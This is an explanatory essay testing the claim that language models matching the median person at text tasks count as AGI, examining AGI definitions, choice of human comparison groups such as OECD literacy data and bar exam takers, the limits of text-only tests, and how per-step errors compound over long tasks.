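# Does matching the median person at text tasks make a language model an AGI?

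## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with abilities about as broad as a human's. Definitions differ on how broad and how good those abilities must be, and which people they should be compared with. For most of its history, the term referred to a distant goal of computer science. Since 2023, some researchers, executives and writers have argued that the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are already AGI.

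*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), is an early and unusually full statement of the claim. They conceded that the models of that year invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They still expected later generations to regard those models as the first true AGIs, much as people now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Abram Demski came to the same view in *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level* (2024). Transformers are the kind of neural network that underlies most language models. In 2026 four professors at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current models are AGI by reasonable standards, as Erika Johnson reports in the university's news story. Sam Altman, the chief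 executive of OpenAI, said more casually on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

The answer matters to forecasters, regulators and companies that buy AI systems. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a predicted date for AGI means little when people mean different things by the word. Demski, for example, had by March 2024 been answering "zero" for about a year when people asked him for the "time to AGI". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the choice of definition could change how policies that mention AGI apply. A company that buys a system because it is labeled AGI may find that the system cannot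 do the job.

### An argument in three premises

The claim is easiest to test when it sets the bar at the median person, the one in the middle of the human range. It then runs:

1. Current language models do text tasks at least as well as the median person.
2. Text tasks are broad enough to stand for general ability.
3. Matching the median person in general ability is enough for AGI.

Therefore current language models are AGI.

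A text task is one whose input and output are entirely text, such as summarising a report or answering a written question. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise fails.

The three premises come from different people, most of whom said something slightly different. The core of premises 1 and 2 comes from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who hold that the leading models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and on which performance can be quantified. But "competently" doesn't specify a percentile, and the last condition excludes any work that nobody knows how to score. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) objected that performance must be measured as well as breadth, because a model that can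 write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is general but not yet good enough.

Demski's wording is weaker than premise 1. He says the models' measured competence usually falls within the human range, which includes scores that beat only one person in twenty. He does give a reason for premise 2. Specialists in language processing had long said that language was "AI-complete", meaning that a system that handled language well enough could also handle any other problem, and Demski thinks events have proved them right.

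*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends premise 3 most bluntly. It argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition that the average person fails is flawed. But the post stops short of the conclusion. It reserves "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and says only that a lesser kind, "baby AGI", clearly exists. Chen and his colleagues go further. According to Johnson, they hold that current models already reach an expert tier, with gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and that to the extent that individual humans have general intelligence, the models have it too.

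### Scoring a model against people

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. The program computes a probability for each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. To produce an answer, the finished model picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model follow instructions instead of merely continuing the text.

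Earlier AI systems each did one job, such as playing chess (IBM's Deep Blue) or translating (SYSTRAN). A language model attempts whatever job the user describes in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, without being retrained. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider it very important because it extends the range of tasks from those the designers foresaw to any that a user can describe. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the models' breadth to training on the public web, which covers a very wide range of topics. The letter adds that developers now improve the models' knowledge in a more piecemeal way than most people realise. Many current models also process images and sound, but premise 1 concerns only text.

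Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a model does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so the results of different systems can be compared. Some began as exams for people, such as the SAT or the American bar exam, and researchers wrote others for machines. A result such as "65 per cent correct" does not show how people would have done. To find that out, somebody has to give the same tasks to a sample of people, whose scores serve as the human baseline.

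A percentile is the percentage of a stated group that a score beats. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing AI systems by the percentage of a human sample that each one outperforms. Suppose that ten people sit a test of 20 questions and get 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18 right. A model gets 13 right, or 65 per cent. It beats seven of the ten people, so it is at the 70th percentile. The median is the point with half the scores below it and half above. Here it is 10, midway between the fifth and sixth scores. A score of 10 beats five of the ten people, so it is at the 50th percentile.

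If ten teachers of the subject take the same test and each gets a different whole-number score from 11 to 20, the model's 13 is higher than only two of their scores. Its percentile falls to 20, even though its answers haven't changed.

The "median person" in premise 1 is also a statistical figure, not an individual. Someone who scores at the median in arithmetic will seldom also do so in spelling, legal reasoning and writing a letter of complaint. Saying that a model beats the median could therefore mean that it does so on average across many tasks, on most of them, or on all of them, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

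### From text to general ability

Premise 2 can be read in two ways, because "stand for" is ambiguous. It could mean that text tasks make up most of general ability, because nearly everything people do with their minds comes down to reading and writing. Or it could mean that text tasks are a sample of general ability, so that a good score on them is evidence of ability at everything else.

Testing people on a sample of tasks works fairly well. Those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, as Scientific American notes, although psychologists disagree about why, and some deny that a single "general intelligence" explains it. Examiners rely on this pattern. A law exam covers a small part of what a lawyer does, but passing it is evidence of wider ability because people who can answer those questions can usually do much more. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that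 a pass is weaker evidence for a model, which may have succeeded because its training was tuned narrowly to that type of question. They wrote in 2023 that the models that passed the qualifying exams for law and medicine were "of course not fully qualified" to practise either.

Jaggedness means that a model is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others. A software developer commenting on *Moving goalposts*, a LessWrong post, said that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was better than him at many things but "utterly incapable" of half his job.

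That is one user's impression, and the unevenness shifts as models improve. The developer also complained that Opus 4.5 could barely run a vending machine, and another reader replied that a second trial of the vending business had already gone better. But the argument has a problem whichever weaknesses a model has. If a model can be at the 90th percentile in one ability and the 10th in another, its text score is a poor guide to untested abilities. Premises 1 and 3 could both be true without the conclusion following, because the model might match the median person at text and fall far short of that person elsewhere.

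Another comment under *Moving goalposts* quotes an account of an extreme case, a program that Sanghi and Dowe described in 2003. The program began as part of an undergraduate's coursework and had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It continued number sequences and found prefixes and suffixes that complete words, both common tasks in IQ tests, and on some of those tests it scored above the human average of 100. It could do nothing else, whereas a person with that score could hold down a job and follow a film. Language models are far broader than this program, so the case does not show that their scores are nearly as misleading. It does show that inferring general ability from a test score, as we routinely do for people, requires separate evidence when a machine takes the test.

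Defenders of the argument can answer in two ways. They can return to the first reading of premise 2, on which text tasks cover general ability so fully that no inference to untested abilities is necessary. The dispute is then about what text tasks leave out. Or they can follow Chen and his colleagues, who point out that no individual human can do every cognitive task either. Human abilities are indeed uneven, but people know how to predict gaps like a doctor's inability to play the violin, while users have had only a few years to learn where a language model will fail.

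### What the word "AGI" asks for

Whether the median is high enough (premise 3) depends on what AGI means, and the term has had more than one meaning from the start. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the risk of an arms race, written for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to work as a brain does.

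Gubrud's paper did not make the term famous. According to Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, Legg came up with the same three words in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used them as the title of a book. Burnell and colleagues quote the book's definition, which requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, an ability to solve varied and complex problems, and an ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. The definition does not compare the system with people. Morris and colleagues, who also include Legg, credit Legg and Goertzel with popularising the simpler idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

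The new name was partly a protest against narrow research. Mitchell told Scientific American that it caught on among computer scientists who felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone whose research had a more limited aim. Demski argues from this history that if AGI meant the opposite of narrow AI, then a model with middling competence at almost everything qualifies. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, also appeals to the word "general". Gubrud's definition doesn't support either argument, since a system that replaces human intelligence in nearly every phase of industry and war has to do much more than match the median person at text tasks.

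The median entered the discussion later. Altman described AGI in 2023 as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. Morris and colleagues put "Competent AGI" at the 50th percentile of adults who already have the skill in question. Both standards use a median, but for different groups of people.

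Morris and colleagues point out that a definition such as "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do" doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Gubrud's tasks included flying an aeroplane. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work", which includes plumbing but not friendship. Mitchell recalls that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and that the standard later became what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of AGI definitions, treats such choices as value judgements that are often mistaken for technical ones.

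The choice of people matters just as much. A commenter under the LessWrong post on average humans observes that most people in the world do not know the rules of chess. A program that merely makes legal moves is therefore above the median for all people, but it would have to beat half of the people who play chess to reach the median among players.

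## Which people the 50th percentile refers to

A percentile depends on the group of people used for comparison (the reference population), so anyone who defends premise 1 has to name one. There are at least six options: all adults, adults who finished upper secondary school, well-educated adults, adults who have the skill in question, people who took a particular test, and professionals who do the work. The median score usually rises from the first of these groups to the last, because the narrower groups leave out people who would have done badly.

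### All adults

The best evidence about adults in general comes from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies on literacy, numeracy and problem solving.

The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines literacy as finding, understanding and evaluating written text. Respondents don't write anything longer than a short answer, and they usually just tap on a sentence or an option. The designers also left out specialised texts from particular jobs, because those require background knowledge. The survey therefore provides a good deal of information about the median reader but none about the median writer of reports.

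Tasks and people share one scale, from 0 to 500 points. A person's score is the difficulty at which that person succeeds 67 per cent of the time. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, someone with 300 points has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at a task of 250 points and a 28 per cent chance at a task of 350. The table below gives a sample task for each level and the average share of adults at that level across the participating OECD countries, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

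| Literacy level | Points | Share of adults | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | Find how long a code in a bank's text message stays valid |
| Level 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | Find the number of docking bases in a short brochure about bicycle hire |
| Level 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | Find out from a six-page website how to order a recycling cart |
| Level 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | Decide which advertised advantages of online courses an employee's account supports |
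| Level 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | Find a statement on which a blogger and the director of a study would agree |
| Level 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | None in the survey |

26.0 per cent of adults score below Level 2, and 57.4 per cent score at Level 2 or below. The median adult is therefore in Level 2, at about 264 points if scores are spread evenly within the level.

The recycling task, at 270 points, is close to that median. The respondent starts on the home page of a community recycling site and has to work out that the answer is under "Frequently Asked Questions". The page names are little help, and the right page mentions recycling carts several times. The median adult gets this right slightly less than two times in three. The online-course task is about 60 points above the median. If the odds for a 300-point reader carry over to lower scores, the median adult fails it more than seven times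 in ten.

That task is not an outlier. Of the 80 literacy tasks in the OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, 48 are at Level 3 or 4, above the median adult's level. People who write about AI tend to spend their time with strong readers, so they may well overestimate the median.

The median also depends on the country. In Chile, 53 per cent of adults are at Level 1 or below, which puts the median Chilean in Level 1. In Japan only 10 per cent are, and the average score of 289 points falls in Level 3. China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria did not take part, so the survey doesn't provide a world median.

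The 50th percentile also depends on the year. NBC Philadelphia reported that the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) reports that the share of adults with low skills rose significantly over the decade in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both rounds of the survey, and fell in only two, Denmark and Finland. Where reading skills decline, a model could gain a few percentiles even if its answers stayed the same.

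Schooling makes a larger difference. Adults with tertiary education (a university degree or similar) scored 33 points higher on average than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who in turn scored 43 points higher than adults who never finished it. Since most levels are 50 points wide, replacing "people who finished school" with "graduates" in premise 1 raises the average by two-thirds of a level. "Well-educated adult" is vaguer than either, because it could mean a graduate or someone who reads a lot. A definition that uses the phrase needs to name a qualification before anyone can collect a sample.

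### Adults who have the skill

Nearly every adult in these countries can read a little, but far fewer can write a computer program, and most people in the world can't write an essay in English. For skills like programming and writing English essays, as for chess, matching the median of all adults takes very little ability.

Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system only with adults who already have the relevant skill. This rule is part of their framework for classifying AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. The following grid combines performance and generality and includes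 some of their examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
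| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The framework classifies a system only by what it can do, regardless of whether it is conscious, works like a brain or has been deployed by a company. Physical skills add to generality, but AGI does not require them. To qualify for a general level, a system must reach the corresponding performance on most cognitive tasks. The framework does not set a number for "most", beyond the expectation that it is a very high percentage, probably below 100.

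"Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Including people who never learned the language would raise a chatbot's percentile. The OECD's literacy figures, by contrast, include adults who gave only a brief doorstep interview because of a language barrier, many of whom the skill rule would exclude.

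But the 50th percentile still depends on who counts as having the skill, and the OECD's shares show how much. If "literate" excludes only the 8.9 per cent of adults below Level 1, the median literate adult is at about the 54th percentile of all adults, which is still in Level 2. If "literate" means Level 2 or better, the rule excludes 26 per cent, and the median literate adult is at the 63rd percentile of all adults, in Level 3. A reader at that level succeeds at many tasks that the median adult usually fails. Both definitions of "literate" are reasonable, and the framework doesn't specify which to use.

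"Levels of AGI" didn't always follow its own rule. It rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but the rule was meant to replace comparisons with "most people". By the paper's definition, Expert means the 90th percentile of adults who can draw, which is a much harder test.

The reference population also changes between Level 1 and Level 2. Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled person, while Level 2 (Competent) compares it with the median skilled person. A model that programs better than 95 per cent of all adults could still be at Level 1, because most of those adults can't program. This largely explains why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could call the chatbots of 2023 AGI while Morris and colleagues called them only Emerging. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the Emerging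 level. They place the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional. They think Competent comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

"Levels of AGI" rates the chatbots of 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding. It rates them as Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depends on getting facts right, and therefore as Emerging overall. The paper describes these judgements as approximate. It proposes no benchmark and does not test a sample of skilled adults.

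The rating also dates from September 2023. The paper's September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left the placings unchanged and classified no newer models. Anyone who cites the rating today as evidence that language models are only Emerging is relying on an opinion about systems that their makers have since replaced several times.

Under the skill rule, the comparison group changes with the task, so a Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping. Hardly anyone belongs to more than a few of those groups. The framework's "50th percentile" therefore requires a far broader range of skills than any person has, and it is a much higher standard than matching the median adult in the OECD's survey.

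### Test takers and professionals

People who sit an exam are the easiest comparison group to use because their scores already exist. But they chose to sit it, and this self-selection can affect what a percentile means. A claim about GPT-4, a model now long obsolete, still illustrates the problem. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it announced a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers.

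GPT-4 scored about 298 on the bar exam, and most states that use the exam require 270. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so the researchers who tested the model relied on an unofficial conversion. It was based on people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score lower than first-timers.

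Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the same score with a different group of test takers. He estimated a percentile for the whole exam and for each of its two halves, one multiple choice and the other written.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
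| July test takers | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

(For the whole exam among those who passed, he gives both 45 and 48.)

The figures in the first two rows come from Illinois score charts. Those in the last two depend on a statistical model, since nobody had published the distribution of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, took the average of 287.6 from official data, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points above that average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

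The percentiles drop in the last row because it excludes people who failed. On the same curve, about 30 in every 100 first-timers score below 270 and fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including all 30 who failed, so it beat 32 of the 70 who passed, or roughly 45 per cent. The essay percentile falls further, from the 42nd to the 15th, because GPT-4's essay score was only a little above the passing standard, and most of the people it had beaten failed.

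The essay figures could be too generous. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and no training in bar exam grading, and they knew at first that they were marking a machine's work. Martínez calculates that if they gave nine points too many, the corrected essay score would be below the 5th percentile of those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6 per cent of answers correct against the original 75.7, but found that it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile of people who passed when it was simply told to answer the question, and at the 82nd when it was given a carefully prepared prompt and worked examples.

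The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, VnExpress reports. But the two sides largely agreed on the score and differed over whom to compare it with. The New York State Bar Association's article *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez as saying that the right comparison group depends on the claim. He would use people sitting the exam for the first time for a claim about test takers, and those who passed for a claim about how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer.

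That seems right, although even people who pass the bar exam only approximate professionals. They have just spent months revising for it, and few have practised law. Employers and licensing boards mostly care whether a candidate passed, so candidates have little reason to aim much higher than the pass mark. A high percentile among those who pass therefore means less than it would on a competitive entrance test. Nearly all adults would fail the exam, so GPT-4 would have been close to the 100th percentile among adults in general. Depending on the comparison group, the same essay score could support any description from "better than almost everyone" to "worse than five lawyers in six".

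### Whether "human" can be defined at all

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. Majumdar's first reason is that "human" does not specify a definite level. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed allowance of time and resources for measuring them. The second reason is that even if researchers agreed on a representative person, that person would not be strictly general. People are good at the tasks that their surroundings and culture prepared them for, and they fail at others that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic.

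Majumdar's complaint about people's differences is correct for the bare phrase, as the bar exam illustrates. But it doesn't rule out filling in what is missing, and his own treatment of AGI suggests how. He holds that claims of general intelligence are undefined until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. He then defines a system's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from that mixture, within those resources.

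The same definition works for a person. Write G(A) for the system's average and G(h) for the average of a person h, and call the reference population P. Then:

percentile of A = 100 × the share of people h in P for whom G(h) is lower than G(A)

The percentile has a definite value once somebody has named P and the other items on Majumdar's list, including the resources that each side may use. Variation among people doesn't prevent this. A percentile needs variation, because if everyone in P got the same score, the only possible values would be 0 and 100. The OECD's survey is an example for one skill, with a stated age range, a list of countries, a year and a fixed pool of tasks. It is a sociological comparison in Majumdar's sense, and governments use it to make policy.

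When people specify a comparison group, they most often leave out its resources. The same person is a different comparator with a search engine than in an exam hall without one. Morris and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the people in a comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer could vary by task. For example, they suggest that a self-driving car should compete with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace.

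Majumdar also argues that people themselves aren't general. This is a problem for anyone who treats AGI as an absolute property, independent of any particular set of tasks. It weakens the argument about the median person much less, because that argument's conclusion only requires abilities about as broad as a human's. His paper does show that "matches the median human" is too incomplete to be true or false unless it specifies a population. A survey can't settle whether that population should be Chileans, graduates or licensed lawyers.

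One way to make the choice less arbitrary would be to compare the model with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. The median adult is too easy to match at uncommon skills, and the median skilled adult is an uneven standard because some skills take a weekend to learn and others take ten years. A month's training would give everyone the same preparation. The model would then be compared with what an ordinary person can learn to do, which is arguably closer to what "general intelligence" means than what people already know.

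The median adult after a month of training is a sensible standard for work that people learn quickly, such as sorting customer complaints or playing chess legally but not well. For professional work, this standard is nearly as low as the median of all adults. The median adult has trouble finding the right page of a recycling website and will not pass the bar exam after four weeks of training, so a model could easily beat that person at law and still be useless to a law firm.

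It would also be expensive to apply, because an evaluator would have to recruit ordinary adults and train them for a month on each task separately. Existing scores couldn't be used instead, because the OECD tested people without training them first, and exam boards hold scores only for candidates who prepared on their own, for as long as they liked. The evaluator would also need a matching rule for whether the model gets worked examples, a month's additional training or only the question. Giving each a month wouldn't make their preparation equal if the model had already been trained on thousands of law textbooks and the person had never opened one.

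## What text tasks cover and what they leave out

Premise 1 also depends on which tasks the model and the people do. A text task has only text as its input and output, whatever its subject. Diagnosing a boiler fault from a tenant's written description is a text task, but diagnosing it from a photograph or repairing the boiler is not. Computer code, tables of figures and chess moves in written notation all count as text. A telephone call counts only once it is transcribed, which loses the caller's tone of voice.

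Text tasks fall roughly into eight kinds. The times in the table are rough guesses for a competent person.

| Kind | Example | Where the necessary information is | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for information | Find the notice period in a lease | In the text | Minutes |
| Writing | Write a letter of complaint | In the instructions and the writer's memory | Half an hour |
| Summarising | Cut a 20-page survey to one page | In the text | An hour or two |
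| Translating | Turn a letter from Polish into English | In the text and the translator's memory | An hour |
| Answering from memory | Name the capital of Peru | In memory | Seconds |
| Reasoning over a written problem | Work out which of three loans costs least | In the text | Minutes |
| Holding a conversation | Advise a tenant who explains a problem bit by bit | In the conversation so far | Up to an hour |
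| Managing a long project | Organise a building repair by email | In messages that arrive over weeks, some only if somebody asks | Weeks |

Every step of the long project is still text, but unlike the other tasks, the project can't be finished in one sitting with all the material at hand. The project's manager has to remember in the third week what somebody mentioned in the first. The human scores discussed so far don't cover this. The OECD's literacy survey tests reading for information, and the bar exam adds writing, memory and reasoning, but neither lasts long enough to test project management.

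### Why Turing used only text

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known text-only test. In his imitation game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

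Turing argued that typed messages separate physical from intellectual abilities fairly sharply. He didn't think a machine should lose marks for its looks, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. He also thought questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a move in a chess endgame. The imaginary respondent declines to write the sonnet and, after about 30 seconds, gets the sum wrong by 100, as a person might.

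Modern office work strengthens his case. Lawyers, programmers, insurance clerks and civil servants receive and deliver much of their work as documents and messages. A system that could handle all of that would do a large share of the world's mental work without eyes or hands.

Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test as a measure of AGI because, in practice, it often shows how easy people are to fool. Johnson reports that interrogators in a 2025 test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. The objection applies to scoring a machine by how well it passes for a person, so an evaluator could avoid it by keeping the typed messages and marking the answers for correctness.

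A more serious limitation is that a person can write about a skill without having it. A good written explanation of how to ride a bicycle shows that the writer knows what people say about cycling, but the writer may be unable to ride. Text tasks therefore fully test only abilities that produce text, such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract. Turing accepted this limitation, and his rules forbid the interrogator to demand practical demonstrations.

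### What short exchanges miss

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties that they think a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Short text exchanges are a poor test of perception, learning, memory and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), which are all on the list.

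Text tasks leave out perception because the writer of the text has already done it. When a tenant writes that a brown ring has appeared on the ceiling near the window, they have looked up, noticed the ring and judged that it matters. The reader only has to reason about it.

Lasting learning is hard to measure with a test of separate questions. A language model can use anything from earlier in the same conversation, but ordinary use doesn't change its internal numbers, so it starts each new conversation from the same point unless the surrounding software supplies saved notes. People keep much of what they learn. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), one contributor singles out the brain's ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

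Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to ask a person for clarification or help when needed. Exams rarely test the second ability, because a fair exam question contains everything the candidate needs. Candidates who are unsure usually do best to guess.

Text tasks barely test timing, because each question waits for its answer. A language model normally runs only when a message arrives. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* article that calls current models AGI, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concede that the models do not start anything unprompted, but argue that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. That may be so, but a good assistant also needs to notice when a reply is overdue.

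Text as a medium excludes only perception and physical action. An evaluator could test the other abilities in writing by teaching a model something on Monday and asking about it on Friday, by omitting a necessary fact from a task, or by not answering one of the model's messages. These tests are slower and more expensive than a list of questions.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Some critics think premise 2 fails because text tasks exclude perception and action. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that acquiring knowledge takes repeated trial and error, and that handling real objects gives better signals for forming concepts than passive input does. On this view, a system that has only read about the world will lack some of the understanding that people get from living in it.

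Chen and his colleagues reply that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They also point to Stephen Hawking, who for many years interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose intelligence nobody doubted. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage, and several philosophers were unconvinced in the comments. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking did have a body, and that the objection is about receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. Daniel Story noted that Chen and his colleagues' article begins by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien could be intelligent without meeting the definition.

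The reply does defeat the demand for movement and speech, because people who can neither walk nor talk, including some who never could, have general intelligence. But most of them can see, hear and feel, so their example does not show that a mind could develop from text alone. Turing used the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to argue that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Yet Keller's teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, which is the kind of contact with the world that *Brain in a Vat* considers important.

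For Morris and colleagues, AGI depends only on what a system can do, so how it acquired its abilities matters less. They allow that some cognitive tasks may need knowledge that only a body can supply. On this view, the embodiment objection becomes a prediction that models trained on text will fail at particular tasks, and evaluators can test that prediction task by task.

Hawking's case also shows that a narrow channel can carry a lot of information over a long period. He supervised students and pursued research problems through it for decades, which gave his colleagues far more evidence of his general ability than one exam could have.

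### A building repair by email

Suppose a tenant reports a damp patch, and the building's manager organises the repair entirely by email. The roofer does the physical work, so the manager's part is a text task as long as nobody sends photographs.

| Day | Step | Kind of text task | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the tenant's report and ask whether the patch grows after rain | Reading, writing | Knowing what is missing |
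| 2 | Check in the lease who pays for the roof | Reading, reasoning | None |
| 3 | Ask three roofers for quotes | Writing | None |
| 8 | Notice that one has not replied and write again | Writing | Timing |
| 10 | Compare two quotes that cover different work | Reasoning | Knowing what is missing |
| 11 | Recommend one to the owner and answer her questions | Conversation | Memory |
| 12 | Agree on a time with the roofer and the tenant, who mentioned on day 1 that she works nights | Writing | Memory, planning |
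| 15 | Postpone because of rain and tell everyone who has the old date | Writing | Memory, replanning |
| 17 | Decide whether to approve £900 for rotten timber or ask the owner | Reasoning | Knowing the limits of one's authority |
| 21 | Have somebody check the ceiling, then compare the invoice with the quote | Reading, reasoning | Memory, perception through another person |

Current language models can draft any of these messages. But a fair test question based on day 12 would have to mention that the tenant works nights, so the model wouldn't need to remember it. On day 8, no message arrives to tell the manager that a roofer hasn't replied. A model that runs only when somebody writes to it would miss this unless the surrounding software started it. A human manager may also learn from the experience and leave that roofer off the list next time.

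Each row of the table contains several smaller steps. Postponing the visit, for example, involves finding out who has the old date, choosing a new one, and writing to each person. Suppose the whole repair comes to 100 steps, that the manager gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (100 times) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

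or about 37 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level. For success rate p per step and overall chance s, the number of steps is

n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, that number rises to about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the model could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Short tests can therefore miss large improvements as well as large weaknesses.

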